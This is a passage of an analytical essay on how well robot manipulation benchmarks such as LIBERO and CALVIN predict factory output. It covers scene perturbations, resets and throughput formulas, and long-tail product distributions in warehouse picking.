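Jiang and colleagues also checked whether policies had overfitted to a benchmark's test conditions. The clearest case was CALVIN, whose most common protocol trains policies on three simulated desks and tests them on a fourth. The coloured blocks can start anywhere within a certain range during training, but the official test always puts them in the same places. When Jiang and colleagues drew the test positions from the training range instead, a VLA called X-VLA fell from an average of 4.17 completed tasks out of five to 3.14, and two older policies fell from 3.24 to 2.50 and from 2.37 to 1.87. X-VLA completed all five tasks in 459 of 1,000 chains, down from 709.

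Both tests used an unfamiliar desk and differed only in the blocks' positions. The new positions were still within the training range, so the official test's fixed positions had made its scores too high. The three policies kept the same order, so in this small sample the official test was a fair guide to their ranking, though a poor one to how well each one performed.

A different weakness of SimplerEnv is that its rules don't restrict where training data comes from. Policies usually train on recordings of a real robot and are then tested in simulation, so a high score would normally suggest that they can cope with a large change of setting. A policy trained in the test's own simulator can score highly without facing that change. Jiang and colleagues trained four small policies, one per task, on 120 scripted demonstrations each, recorded in that simulator with the objects within 2.5 mm and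 15 degrees of their test positions. The policies succeeded in 91 of 96 rollouts (94.8%). X-VLA, which is about 40 times larger and has broad pretraining on real and simulated robots, had a reported score of 92 of 96 (95.8%).

The researchers adjusted their scripted demonstrations until the small policies worked, so 94.8% is proof that the score is reachable this way, not an estimate of how well such policies usually do. Adjusting demonstrations like this counts as a loophole on a benchmark, but it would be good practice in a factory, where the sensible place to record them is the station where the robot will work.

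### What happens when the scene changes

Several groups have changed LIBERO's scenes and retested the same policies. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ with 50 rollouts per task after altering the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings. Policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time on standard LIBERO dropped to 0% in some conditions, mostly when objects were moved or the task changed slightly. With objects moved in the Goal suite, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$ never succeeded, and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 38% of the time.

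How they failed is more informative than the averages. When the researchers removed the bottle of salad dressing the robot was supposed to fetch, the arm still went to the usual spot and closed its gripper. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, it fetched the dressing as before.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background and image noise. In the worst cases, success rates fell from about 95% to below 30%. $\pi_0$ fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. A camera on the robot's wrist helped a lot. When the main camera moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7% of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8% without one. Extra clutter did little harm to several of the policies,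 but moving the target object did a lot.

Rewording the instructions had a fairly small effect, and Fei and colleagues concluded that the policies largely ignore language. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original object.

Later tests suggest that whether a policy uses its instruction depends on the suite. Ide and colleagues swapped instructions in the Goal suite, where all ten tasks start from one shared scene. Every policy they tested carried out the new instruction in at least 75.8% of rollouts, and none ever did the old task. Without the instruction, Grachev and colleagues' lookup program scored 99.6% on the Object suite but only 8.8% on the Goal suite, about what it would get by always doing the same one of the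 ten tasks. In the Object suite, the image alone identifies the task, so a policy trained there doesn't need to learn to use the instruction, and leaving it blank doesn't lower the policy's score.

Faults in the perturbed tests also caused some of the drop in scores. LIBERO-Plus adds stray technical text, such as "view 0 0 100 0 initstate 381", to 84.7% of its instructions. When Ide and colleagues removed this text, one version of SmolVLA rose from 7.3% to 59.0% on the Object suite, though eight of the ten policies changed by 8.2 points or less. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a LIBERO-PRO task that instructed the policy to turn on the stove but counted success only if the stove was off. In another task, the table changed but the objects kept their old heights, so they fell from mid-air. Fixing the faults raised one policy's success on a LIBERO-PRO task by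 52.8 points. They also found a false success in RoboTwin 2.0, where Jiang and colleagues' probe had not come close to the best scores. A policy knocked a bottle off the table without grasping it, and the rollout counted as a success because the bottle rolled into the region defined as the bin.

*LIBERO-X*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, adds changes cumulatively over five levels, because real sites rarely change one thing at a time. Level 1 has small shifts in position. Levels 2 to 5 add, in order, larger shifts, rearranged scenes, objects with a new look or of an unfamiliar kind, and reworded instructions. $\pi_{0.5}$ was the best of the five policies at every level, scoring 65.2% at level 1, then 53.2%, 36.0%, 24.1% and 18.0%.

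The drop from level 1 to level 5 is the finding to take from LIBERO-X. The low scores at level 1 probably have other causes. Wang and colleagues trained the policies on their own set of 2,520 demonstrations for 600 tasks, or about four per task, compared with 50 per task in LIBERO. They also stopped each rollout at 1.1 times the average time a person took.

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* introduces *LIBERO-Gen*, a similar attempt to separate the kinds of change. $\pi_{0.5}$ again did best, scoring 64.0% on new combinations of familiar spatial arrangements but 21.2% on new combinations of familiar tasks.

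### Memorisation or weak generalisation

Zhou and colleagues read these drops as proof that the policies had memorised LIBERO. Jiang and colleagues argue that the tests cannot prove this, because the changed scenes lie outside the range of the training data, so a drop may only reflect weak generalisation rather than overfitting. A test for overfitting has to keep its changes inside the training range, as they did with the block positions on CALVIN. When they redrew LIBERO's starting states with the benchmark's own generator and ran 10,000 rollouts for each of three policies, success rates changed by less than one point.

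A policy that had overfitted to LIBERO's 50 stored starting states would do worse for a buyer than its published score, even in a faithful copy of LIBERO's conditions, whereas one that only generalises weakly would match that score until the conditions changed.

On LIBERO the evidence favours weak generalisation, but redrawing the starting states leaves some doubt because the new states come from the same generator. Where an object hardly moves, a policy that looks for it will score the same as one that reaches for its usual place. Ide and colleagues separated the two by moving the target 4 to 12 cm. To make sure the task was still possible, they kept only the placements where another VLA succeeded at least 75% of the time. X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ both scored about 98% on the standard states, but at the new placements X-VLA scored 22.1% and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 89.5%. In one task, X-VLA succeeded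 in every rollout before the target was moved 8 cm and failed in every rollout after.

So the charge of memorisation applies much more to X-VLA than to $\pi_{0.5}$, at least for object positions, and their LIBERO scores don't show this difference. Even $\pi_{0.5}$'s result depends on how many actions the arm carries out between camera images. It got 89.5% with ten actions and 40.2% with the default of 50.

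Some developers already draw only modest conclusions from LIBERO scores. *APT* (2026) introduces a policy that scores 96.1% on the benchmark, but it describes LIBERO as mainly a measure of performance on tasks inside the training distribution and does not use the score to claim superiority.

### Newer policies on the changed scenes

The 2025 studies are out of date in one respect, because newer policies do much better on LIBERO-Plus. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) reports average success rates over the benchmark's variants of 53.6% for $\pi_0$ and 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a policy trained only on the standard demonstrations, about two points ahead of $\pi_{0.5}$. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0, without extra training, succeeded in 80.0% of the 10,030 variants, compared with 96.75% on standard LIBERO. *Dynin-Robotics* (2026) reports less favorable results for another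 new policy.

| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Instruction reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% |
| Dynin-Robotics | 98.1% | 59.8% | 48.2% | 85.0% |
| ΔWAM | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% | 91.2% |

The four standard scores are within four points of each other, but the scores range from 6.6% to 96.2% when the starting pose changes. Even the newest policy in the table loses more than a third of its successes when the camera is moved, though the best of the other policies keeps about 76%.

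The improvement is real, but by Jiang and colleagues' rule a high LIBERO-Plus score is also weak evidence. Grachev and colleagues' lookup program scored 82.4% on a sample of 420 LIBERO-Plus variants, better than seven of the nine VLAs they tested and only three points behind $\pi_{0.5}$. Most of the variants change how the scene looks but require nearly the same movements, so old demonstrations still work.

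Developers can also train on the changes themselves. *FAVR* (2026) describes a policy with an add-on network, trained on 14,347 perturbed demonstrations, for use on LIBERO-Plus. *Libra-VLA* (2026) reports one result without such training and another, 82.3%, with it. A score obtained with such training no longer measures how a policy handles unfamiliar conditions, and it may not carry over to other changes. On LIBERO-X, Wang and colleagues found that a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus succeeded in 0.9% of rollouts at the easiest level, against 29.0% for the same model trained on their own more varied demonstrations.

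All of these policies learned from demonstrations of the tasks or of similar ones. None of these studies tested the language-model agents that overtook VLAs on other benchmarks in the autumn, which train on few or no such demonstrations and so have much less to copy.

### A site where little changes

The perturbation studies matter to a buyer only to the extent that the site changes, and engineers often work hard to keep it from changing. At the lathe, a tray holds every blank in place, the camera has a rigid mount and the lighting is constant. A good fixture would allow less movement than the 1.9 cm in LIBERO's Object suite. If someone also records demonstrations at that station, the job stays inside the training distribution by design. A policy that repeats what the demonstrators did could then be adequate, and its inability to follow written instructions would not matter, because the job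 is always the same.

A fall to 0% in LIBERO-PRO is therefore no reason to reject a policy for a job in which nothing moves. A LIBERO score still does not predict how well the policy will work at the lathe, because that station has its own parts and tolerances, and the policy would need new training there anyway.

But a robot's hardware and set-up drift even when nobody intends it. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept LIBERO's tasks and changed only the hardware and set-up, for example by twisting the camera, raising the table, wearing down the gripper pads or throwing off the calibration between camera and arm. It used five levels of severity, the first of which is ordinary drift, such as a camera twisted by 2 degrees or a table 1 cm too high. Success averaged over eight policies was 93.2% with no fault, and 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% at levels one to five.

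Cui and colleagues treat the first level as harmless, which is fair by research standards. On a production line, it would mean about a quarter more failures, 8.6 in 100 instead of 6.8. The most severe levels matter less in practice, since staff would probably notice a camera pointing 25 degrees off. The middle levels are more worrying. At level 3, moving the main camera to a new position was the most damaging fault, and the average success rate was 44.8%.

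Training on varied images helped only with faults that show up in the camera image. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on LIBERO-Plus scored higher than the original with a twisted camera (86.7% against 70.1%), but not with a calibration error (66.3% against 67.3%). Calibration errors hardly affected X-VLA, perhaps because it outputs the hand's target position instead of a small step from its current one, but its score fell to 29.5% when the camera moved. X-VLA had the highest score of the eight policies when there was no fault, but came sixth when Cui and colleagues averaged over all the faults. A plant that chose by the standard score would have picked a policy that depends heavily on the camera staying in place. These results come from simulation with one fault at a time, so the exact percentages won't carry over to a real cell.

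Planned changes are harder to avoid than drift. If a machine shop switches to a longer part, the place to grip it may shift by several centimetres, and X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$ performed differently under a shift of that size. If a warehouse buys totes with a thicker base, every item sits higher. Jiang and colleagues tested a similar change in SimplerEnv's block-stacking task by starting the blocks on top of other blocks instead of on the table. X-VLA's success rate fell from 59.7% to 31.3%, although its training data included stacked blocks.

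Adapting a policy closely to one site can make it perform worse after the next change. Ide and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ further on scripted demonstrations of three single tasks, in seven ways, and success at shifted placements fell every time. In one task it fell from 93.3% to 34.7% while the standard score stayed at 100%. With LIBERO's own human demonstrations the average loss was 6.6 points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the data. A plant that changes parts every few weeks should still expect to record new demonstrations at each changeover, and to test the robot again with the new parts before relying on the old success rate.

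## Resets and continuous operation

In nearly every test described so far, on both standard and altered scenes, the robot began each attempt from a fresh setup. On a production line, it has to continue from wherever the last cycle ended.

### What a reset does to the score

Resets make rollouts independent of each other. If the arm drops a can in rollout 12, the can is back on the table for rollout 13. A score of 95% over 500 rollouts therefore has a standard error of about one percentage point. On a production line, one jam can spoil the next 20 cycles, so 500 cycles may give a much less precise estimate of the robot's success rate than 500 rollouts do.

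Each attempt also starts from a good state. The success rate estimates

$$P(\text{success} \mid s_0 \sim \rho)$$

where $s_0$ is the starting state and $\rho$ the distribution of prepared starts. On a line, the robot may inherit a fallen part or a half-closed gripper from the cycle before. The prepared starts normally include neither.

A failed trial also counts only as a zero in the average. If someone spends five minutes cleaning up after it, the score doesn't include that time.

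Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) formalized this difference for robots that learn by trial and error in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*. Their "deployed" evaluation tests a policy from prepared starts, while their "continuing" evaluation averages the robot's results over its whole working life. They put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, a range that includes LIBERO's time limits of 280 and 520 steps. They considered it reasonable for a person to intervene with an autonomous robot every few hours or days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

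### Output when someone has to clear up

The cost of failures is easy to put into a formula. Suppose a cycle takes $c$ seconds and fails with probability $f$, and clearing a failure takes $r$ seconds, including the wait for someone to arrive. Every cycle takes $c$ seconds and a share $f$ of them take $r$ more, so the average is $c + f r$. Each cycle yields a good unit with probability $1-f$. Over a long run, output is the average yield per cycle divided by the average time per cycle:

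$$\text{good units per hour} = \frac{(1-f)\times 3600}{c + f\,r}$$

The table shows the result for a one-minute cycle ($c = 60$) and five minutes to clear a failure ($r = 300$).

| Cycles that fail | Good units per hour | Time stopped per hour | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46 | 12 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 1% | 57 | 3 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.1% | 60 | 18 seconds | 17 hours |

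A robot that never failed would make 60 units an hour. At a 5% failure rate, the station makes about 14 fewer. About two of those are failed units, and the other 12 are units the robot would have made while it waited.

Waiting time can matter as much as the failure rate because the formula multiplies the two. If the only attendant is busy with other machines and takes half an hour to clear each failure, a robot that fails in 1% of cycles, and would score 99% on a benchmark, also makes only 46 good units an hour.

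Some researchers already count reset time when they measure output. *SuperSuit* (2026), which introduces a system for teleoperating mobile robots, reports an "effective throughput" for its policies, based on the success rate and the average time per trial. That time includes timeouts, safety stops, recovery and resets.

The formula assumes that $f$ is the same in every cycle, whatever happened in the last one. It may not be.

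### What one cycle leaves for the next

Let $f_0$ be the probability of failure after a good cycle, and $f_1$ the probability after a failed cycle that nobody has cleared up. In the long run, the share $p$ of cycles that fail satisfies $p = (1-p)f_0 + p f_1$, which gives

$$p = \frac{f_0}{1 + f_0 - f_1}$$

A benchmark with resets measures only $f_0$. If $f_0$ is 5% and a failure doesn't affect the next cycle, $f_1$ and $p$ are also 5%. If half the cycles after a failure also fail, $f_1$ is 50% and $p$ rises to 9%. With $f_1$ at 90%, a third of all cycles fail. With $f_1$ at 100%, every cycle after the first failure fails until someone intervenes.

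Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, tested continuous operation on a small 3D-printed arm. One policy places a cube in a tray and another takes it out, so the two can alternate without anyone resetting the scene. The placing policy succeeded on its first attempt when run alone. In the loop it failed all five times, because each attempt began with the arm wherever the previous one had left it, whereas every demonstration had begun from a fixed home position. Returning the arm to that position between attempts, which takes about five seconds, solved the problem.

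Even then, the placing policy succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts (60%) in the loop, compared with 10 of 10 in the test, where a person placed the cube. The samples are small, but if the true success rates were equal, 10 successes in 10 trials would occur only about 1% of the time. A likely reason for the drop is that in the loop the cube started wherever the other policy had put it down.

Failures did not come in streaks, however. Placing attempts straight after a failed one succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), about the same rate as placing attempts overall. In most failures, the gripper released the cube beside the tray, leaving it on the table for another try. Thirteen cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the simple formula with a constant $f$ seems adequate for this arm, as long as the arm returns to its home position each time and a person fetches cubes that end up out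 of reach.

Homing and checking whether the attempt had worked took about a quarter of the robot's time. Homing can still increase output. If it adds five seconds to a 60-second cycle and cuts failures from 5% to 1%, output rises from 46 to 52 units an hour.

Cubes out of reach are the more serious problem. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) had two VLAs practise moving objects around a simulated table, with a reset after every task, every four tasks or every 32. With fewer resets, the objects drifted apart until some lay beyond the arm's reach, and success peaked after each reset and then declined. After training with a reset every 32 tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 0% of its tests and SpatialVLA in 2%, compared with 65% for both after training with a reset after every task.

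Wu and colleagues then reset the scene whenever an object had become unreachable. SpatialVLA reached 64% with this rule and 14% without it. The arm returned to its home position between tasks in both cases, so most of the drop in performance came from states that the robot could not undo. In the formula, a cube beside the tray leaves $f_1$ about equal to $f_0$, while a cube on the floor makes $f_1$ equal to 100%.

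### Chains of steps

A single cycle can also contain several steps that depend on each other. Fitting a part may involve picking it up, turning it, lining it up, inserting it, pressing it into place and letting go. If each of the six steps succeeds 95% of the time and any failure ruins the cycle, the cycle succeeds $0.95^6$, or about 74%, of the time. Raising that to 95% would require each step to succeed just over 99% of the time.

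This calculation assumes that each step works as well in the chain as it does alone. *BOSS* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption in a simulator built on LIBERO. It changed one detail in each of 44 single-step tasks, such as putting a potato in the bowl that the robot had to move. An earlier step might have caused each change, and none made the task harder. OpenVLA did worse on 66% of the tasks, and on those it lost 54% of its successes on average. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, since it leaves out tasks where the change happened to make no difference or to help.

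They also ran ten chains of three steps each. Most chains succeeded less often than the single-step rates would predict, even though the arm returned to a neutral position after every step. OpenVLA was trained on more varied data, with about 30 times as many demonstrations, but still succeeded only 54% of the time on the altered tasks. These are older policies with no wrist camera, so newer ones may well lose less performance.

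A chain can also succeed more often than the simple calculation suggests if the robot can retry failed steps. If each step in the six-step cycle allowed one retry with the same 95% chance of success, the whole cycle would succeed 98.5% of the time. But a retry has the same chance only if the failed attempt left everything as it was.

### Retry, recovery and human reset

A robot can get past a failure in three ways, which take very different amounts of effort. In a retry, the policy repeats an action from nearly the same state, for example after the gripper closes on air without moving the part. In a recovery, the robot must adapt to or undo something the failure changed before it can continue. In a human reset, a person does that work.

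Benchmarks count a rollout as a success however many retries it takes, as long as it finishes in time. On a production line, each retry adds a few seconds to the cycle. If the one-minute robot with a 5% failure rate could correct four out of five failures itself, in ten seconds each, the average cycle would grow by 0.4 seconds, only 1% of cycles would need a person, and output would rise from 46 to 56 units an hour.

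Current policies are poor at this, partly because they often don't react when an action has failed. In tests reported in *CLIFT* (2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ let a bottle slip and tip over, then carried out the rest of the insertion with an empty hand.

*LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies can recover from failures partway through a task. The team ran several policies on LIBERO's 130 tasks and collected the failures. A vision-language model found the point in each video where the attempt went wrong, human reviewers checked its labels, and the team saved the simulator's state as a new starting point. This gave 2,178 scenarios. The policy under test gets the original instruction and up to 520 steps (26 seconds) to finish the task, with the objects shifted by up to 2 cm. It makes ten attempts at each scenario, half starting with the gripper open and half with it closed.

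The scenarios fall into four levels, depending on what the robot has to do. The last column averages the published results for six policies over four groups of tasks.

| Level | What the robot must do | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeat the action | The gripper missed, and the object is still in place | 33% |
| 2 | Change how it acts | A coffee pot has fallen on its side and needs a different grip | 22% |
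| 3 | Restore the object first | A failed grasp has pushed a bowl out of position | 14% |
| 4 | Clear up something else first | A bowl blocks the way to a bottle | 3% |

The same policies do very well on standard LIBERO. GR00T N1.5 averaged 86.5% there but 17.8% on the recovery scenarios. Rankings also changed on the largest group of tasks, where Wan2-Policy scored 14.4 points higher than GR00T N1.5 in the standard test but 5 points lower after a failure.

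These averages are probably lower than a policy's recovery rate in ordinary use, because the scenarios come from failed attempts and likely leave out easy slips that a policy corrected on its own. In one group of tasks, the published figures for $\pi_0$ and OpenVLA-OFT are identical at all four levels, which may be a copying error. The decline from level 1 to level 4 is more reliable than any one policy's score.

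Training on recoveries helped only a little. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues added 3,184 human demonstrations of recoveries to the training data, GR00T N1.5 rose from 17.8% to 21.2% on the recovery scenarios and from 86.5% to 87.2% on standard LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT improved on the recovery scenarios but fell from 97.1% to 96.6% on the standard tasks. A policy trained to recover from a failure must still detect that it has failed. All the policies recovered less often as the number of actions between camera images rose from 4 to 32.

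### Testing robots without a person to reset them

Manual resets take a lot of work. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of OpenVLA needed more than 100 hours of human labour for about 2,500 rollouts, and presents a system that does the same work automatically. After each rollout, a trained classifier judges from a camera image whether the attempt succeeded. A second policy, trained on about 100 demonstrations, then resets the scene. If the reset fails several times, the system messages a person on call.

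One robot completed about 850 rollouts of opening and closing a drawer in 24 hours and needed human help three times. Across five tasks and six policies, the automatic scores correlated with scores from human-run tests at 0.942 on average. Automatic resets can therefore replace manual ones for comparing policies on simple tasks.

In the 24-hour run, the robot needed three interventions in 850 rollouts (0.35%), each taking about a minute of someone's time. Assuming that a person would take 30 minutes to respond by day and eight hours at night, the team estimated that the robot would work for about 19 of the 24 hours, losing five hours to problems that took about three minutes to fix. In a separate run of 450 rollouts, the success rate fell after about eight hours, long after a 50-rollout test would have ended. The team attributed the drop to overheating motors and now pauses the robot for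 20 minutes every six hours.

Even this score misses some failures. Many rollouts ended in a motor failure after the arm hit something, and the system repeated them and left them out of the results. Each of these failures would stop a production line. In three of 50 rollouts that the team checked by hand, the reset had failed and the classifier wrongly recorded a success, presumably because the object was still where the previous attempt had put it.

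Resets become much harder as tasks get longer, because a task with four steps can go wrong at any of them and leave a different mess each time. In *From Rollout to Reset*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a set of small reset skills, such as closing a drawer or putting a lemon back on its plate. Their system, HALTER, uses a language model to decide which skills to use and in what order. On four multi-step tasks, it restored the scene in 76% of rollouts, compared with 52% for the AutoEval method. It cut human interventions from 100 to 25 per 100 rollouts, but each rollout took 121 seconds, compared with 53 when a person reset the scene by hand.

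Putting things back is a manipulation task too, and these results suggest that it is often about as hard as the task being tested. They also show that robots are far from being able to clear up after themselves on a line, where a failure can leave the scene in more states than it can in a laboratory task with a few known objects. Neither system tests continuous work directly, because both aim to start every rollout from a prepared state.

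*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to continuous operation. In its real-robot test, the testers set the arm's position once at the start and then let the policy run without resets. If the arm hardly moved for two seconds, a rule opened the gripper for one second to free it. The result was successes divided by total time. However, the testers left attempts out of the success rate if the robot pushed hard enough to knock a fixture loose.

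Researchers who train robots by trial and error have worked on resets for longer, because a robot that needs thousands of attempts would otherwise need thousands of resets. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) found that learning was harder without resets, and much harder when the robot relied on camera images. *Reset-Free Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Task Learning* (2021) addressed this by choosing tasks that undo each other, as Telrandhe and Sharma later did with their cube and tray.

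Training with few resets can also prepare a policy for continuous work. Wu and colleagues trained some policies with a reset after every task and others with a reset after every four, then gave each policy four tasks in a row. Both kinds did about equally well on the first task. On the second, OpenVLA succeeded 40% of the time when trained with fewer resets and 26% when trained with more. For SpatialVLA the figures were 33% and 18%, and the gaps were wider by the fourth task. These success rates are far too low for a factory, but policies coped better with untidy scenes if they had practised in them.

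### Human work that papers leave out

To use the throughput formula, a buyer needs to know how often people stepped in and how long it took them, but most papers do not report this. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what it takes to get a general robot model working on a particular robot, notes that papers often give little detail about camera readjustments, manual stops and manual cleanup after failures. Two systems with the same success rate may have needed very different amounts of this work.

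They looked for this information in the papers and public supplements of nine well-known groups of methods, chosen as examples. For seven, they could not find counts of safety stops, interventions and recoveries. For three, they could not find enough detail about set-up or calibration. Without the counts, nobody outside the laboratory can work out $f$ and $r$ from the published results, though a missing count doesn't mean that people stepped in often.

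In the same survey, three researchers sorted 21 groups of methods by the main work left to do on a new robot, such as matching the controller or making stable contact. They placed none under safety and recovery. Domae and colleagues take this to mean that stopping safely and resuming after a failure is not yet a central research aim, rather than that the problem is solved.

### When the station supplies the reset

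Conveyor picking is the hard case for this argument. If a robot misses a part on a moving belt, the belt carries that part away and brings another. Every attempt therefore starts with a new part in roughly the usual position, and $r$ is close to zero. Sharma and colleagues gave rubbish sorting as an example of a job where the workplace can supply resets with little human effort.

*LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a set of simulated factory tasks, includes conveyors that deliver a part every four, five or six seconds. It reports the number of chances this gives the robot (600 an hour at six seconds) separately from the number of good parts the robot handles. At six seconds, a robot that misses 5% of parts but never stops the belt handles 570 an hour. If every miss stopped the belt for five minutes, it would handle 163. Its benchmark score would be 95% in both cases, which would be a good forecast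 of the share of parts it handles when misses don't stop the belt.

So the gap between score and output depends heavily on how engineers build the station. A belt replaces the part but does not reset the arm, so a gripper that is still half-closed, or a suction cup with a torn bag stuck to it, will spoil the next pick as well. A fixed routine between picks, such as opening the gripper and returning to a home position, can fix much of this but adds a little cycle time. A person may also have to handle the missed parts at the end of the belt.

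At the lathe, a crooked blank stays in the clamp until someone removes it, and the machine cannot start the next part. But the cycle is long, so each stop loses fewer parts. With a 200-second cycle and ten minutes to clear a failure, a robot that fails in 1% of cycles makes 17.3 parts an hour instead of 18, and one that fails in 5% of cycles makes 14.9.

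## Rare and unfamiliar objects

The output formula for a station uses a single failure rate, $f$, for every cycle. That is reasonable at the lathe, where every blank is the same part. At a picking station, the chance of failure depends on the item in the tote, which the robot may never have handled before.

If $p(x)$ is the share of picks that involve product $x$, and $s(x)$ is the robot's success rate on that product, the success rate for the whole site is

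$$S = \sum_x p(x)\,s(x)$$

A benchmark averages a robot's performance over a small set of objects, while performance at a site is an average over the objects handled there. The two averages can differ because the site handles many objects that each appear rarely or because its mix of products has shifted, and these causes need different remedies.

A long tail is a very large number of objects or situations that are each rare but together make up a large share of the work. It can be stable, since a warehouse could sell the same million products in the same proportions every year, and still nobody could test a robot on all of them. Distribution shift is a change in $p$ itself, for example when more toys arrive before Christmas or a supplier switches from boxes to bags, and it can happen at a site with only three products. More testing helps with a stable tail because the sample gradually covers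 more of it. It helps much less with a shift because the old results come from a mix that no longer exists. The altered LIBERO scenes, with moved cameras and objects, mostly measured the effect of shifts.

### Tens of objects: the Amazon challenges

The Amazon Picking Challenge began with a small set of objects, which the organisers gradually made less predictable. In 2015, each robot had 20 minutes to take 12 items from a shelf, and the organisers had chosen the 25 products beforehand. About half of the 26 teams scored zero. The winning team, from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten correct items and one wrong one. *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (Correll, Bekris and colleagues, 2016) puts the best robot at about 30 items an hour with a 16% failure rate, while a person doing a harder version of the job sorts about 400 an hour with very few errors.

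Even the 25 known products varied more than the organisers had planned. The rubber duck only sometimes came in a plastic bag, which made a big difference to the robots' vision software, and the crayon boxes had two designs. The organisers let each team choose which version to face, but Correll and colleagues point out that a real system would have to cope with both. The lighting in the hall also caused trouble, and one team taped an umbrella to the top of its robot to block the light.

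The 2016 Amazon Picking Challenge used a set of 39 items. Team Delft won both tasks, picking nine of 12 items from the shelf and stowing 11 of 12. Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues (2016) report in *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* that the team trained its recognition software on about 20,000 images of the competition products and wrote extra grasping rules for individual products that caused problems. This worked well for 39 items, but nobody could do it by hand for a whole warehouse.

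In the 2017 Amazon Robotics Challenge, half the items in each run were new to the teams, who received them 45 minutes beforehand. Amazon's Joey Durham, the contest chair, said in the company's *Australian Centre for Robotic Vision from Australia Wins Grand Championship* (2017) that the organisers had changed the rules to make the contest harder and to attract more fields of robotics. The champion robot, Cartman, stowed 14 of 16 items and picked all nine in 27 minutes. *Cartman* (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017) describes how the team photographed each new item in seven positions, which took about seven minutes with software that outlined the items automatically, and then retrained the recognition network until shortly before the run.

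*Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (Zeng, Song and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that won the 2017 stowing task without any retraining. The system picked up each item before identifying it. A network rated points in the camera image for four ways of grasping, two with suction and two with fingers, and the arm tried the best-rated grasp. The arm then held the item up to the cameras, and software matched it to product photos of the kind found on the web. This was the only system to stow every item, known and new, within the time limit.

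So by 2017 unfamiliar objects were no longer a fundamental obstacle. But the contests still used only a few dozen objects, and a run with 16 items can't show how a robot handles an item that turns up once in 100,000 picks.

### A million products

Mitash, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ARMBench*, write that modern warehouses process millions of unique objects, and new ones keep arriving. How much this matters depends on how demand is spread. A common rough model is Zipf's law, in which the second most popular product sells half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. For $N$ products, the share of picks that go to the $m$ best sellers is then

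$$\frac{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m}{1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1N}$$

If the number of times each product is picked is inversely proportional to its popularity rank, the top 50 products in a catalogue of a million account for about 31% of picks. The top 1,000 account for 52%, and the other 999,000 account for 48%.

Suppose a robot succeeds on 99% of picks among those top 1,000 products and 80% of picks among the rest. On a benchmark made from the 50 best sellers, it would score 99%. At the site it would succeed about 90% of the time, so it would fail ten times as often as on the benchmark. Raising the success rate on the top 1,000 to 100% would add only half a point to the site's overall rate, while raising the rest from 80% to 90% would add nearly five.

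The benchmark could also rank robots in the wrong order. A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time on the top 1,000 objects and 70% on the rest would score higher on the benchmark than one with rates of 98% and 90%, but its overall success rate at the site would be 85%, compared with 94% for the other robot.

These numbers depend on the assumptions. If demand falls off a little faster, with sales proportional to $1/k^{1.2}$ for the $k$-th most popular product, the top 1,000 account for 82% of picks and the site's success rate is about 96%. The 80% is also invented. A warehouse would need its own sales records and its own results on rare items to do this calculation properly.

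### How often the next item will be new

Under the same model with exponent 1, after $n$ picks the chance that the next one involves a product the robot has never picked is $\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)^n$.

| Picks so far | Chance that the next product is new to the robot |
|---|---|
| 500 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 47% |
| 1,000,000 | 15% |
| 10,000,000 | 3% |

A typical benchmark test consists of 500 picks. A station that handles 510 items an hour would need about 12 weeks of non-stop work to reach a million picks, and more than two years to reach ten million. A thousand robots working at that rate and sharing their data would reach ten million in less than a day.

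A real site does not know the probabilities $p_k$, but it can estimate the chance of a new item from a simple count. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

$$P(\text{next item is new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of picks so far and $N_1$ is the number of products that came up exactly once. The reasoning is easy to follow if one imagines removing a single pick from the records. That pick would have been new, compared with all the others, only if its product appeared nowhere else. The share of picks for which this is true is $N_1/N$.

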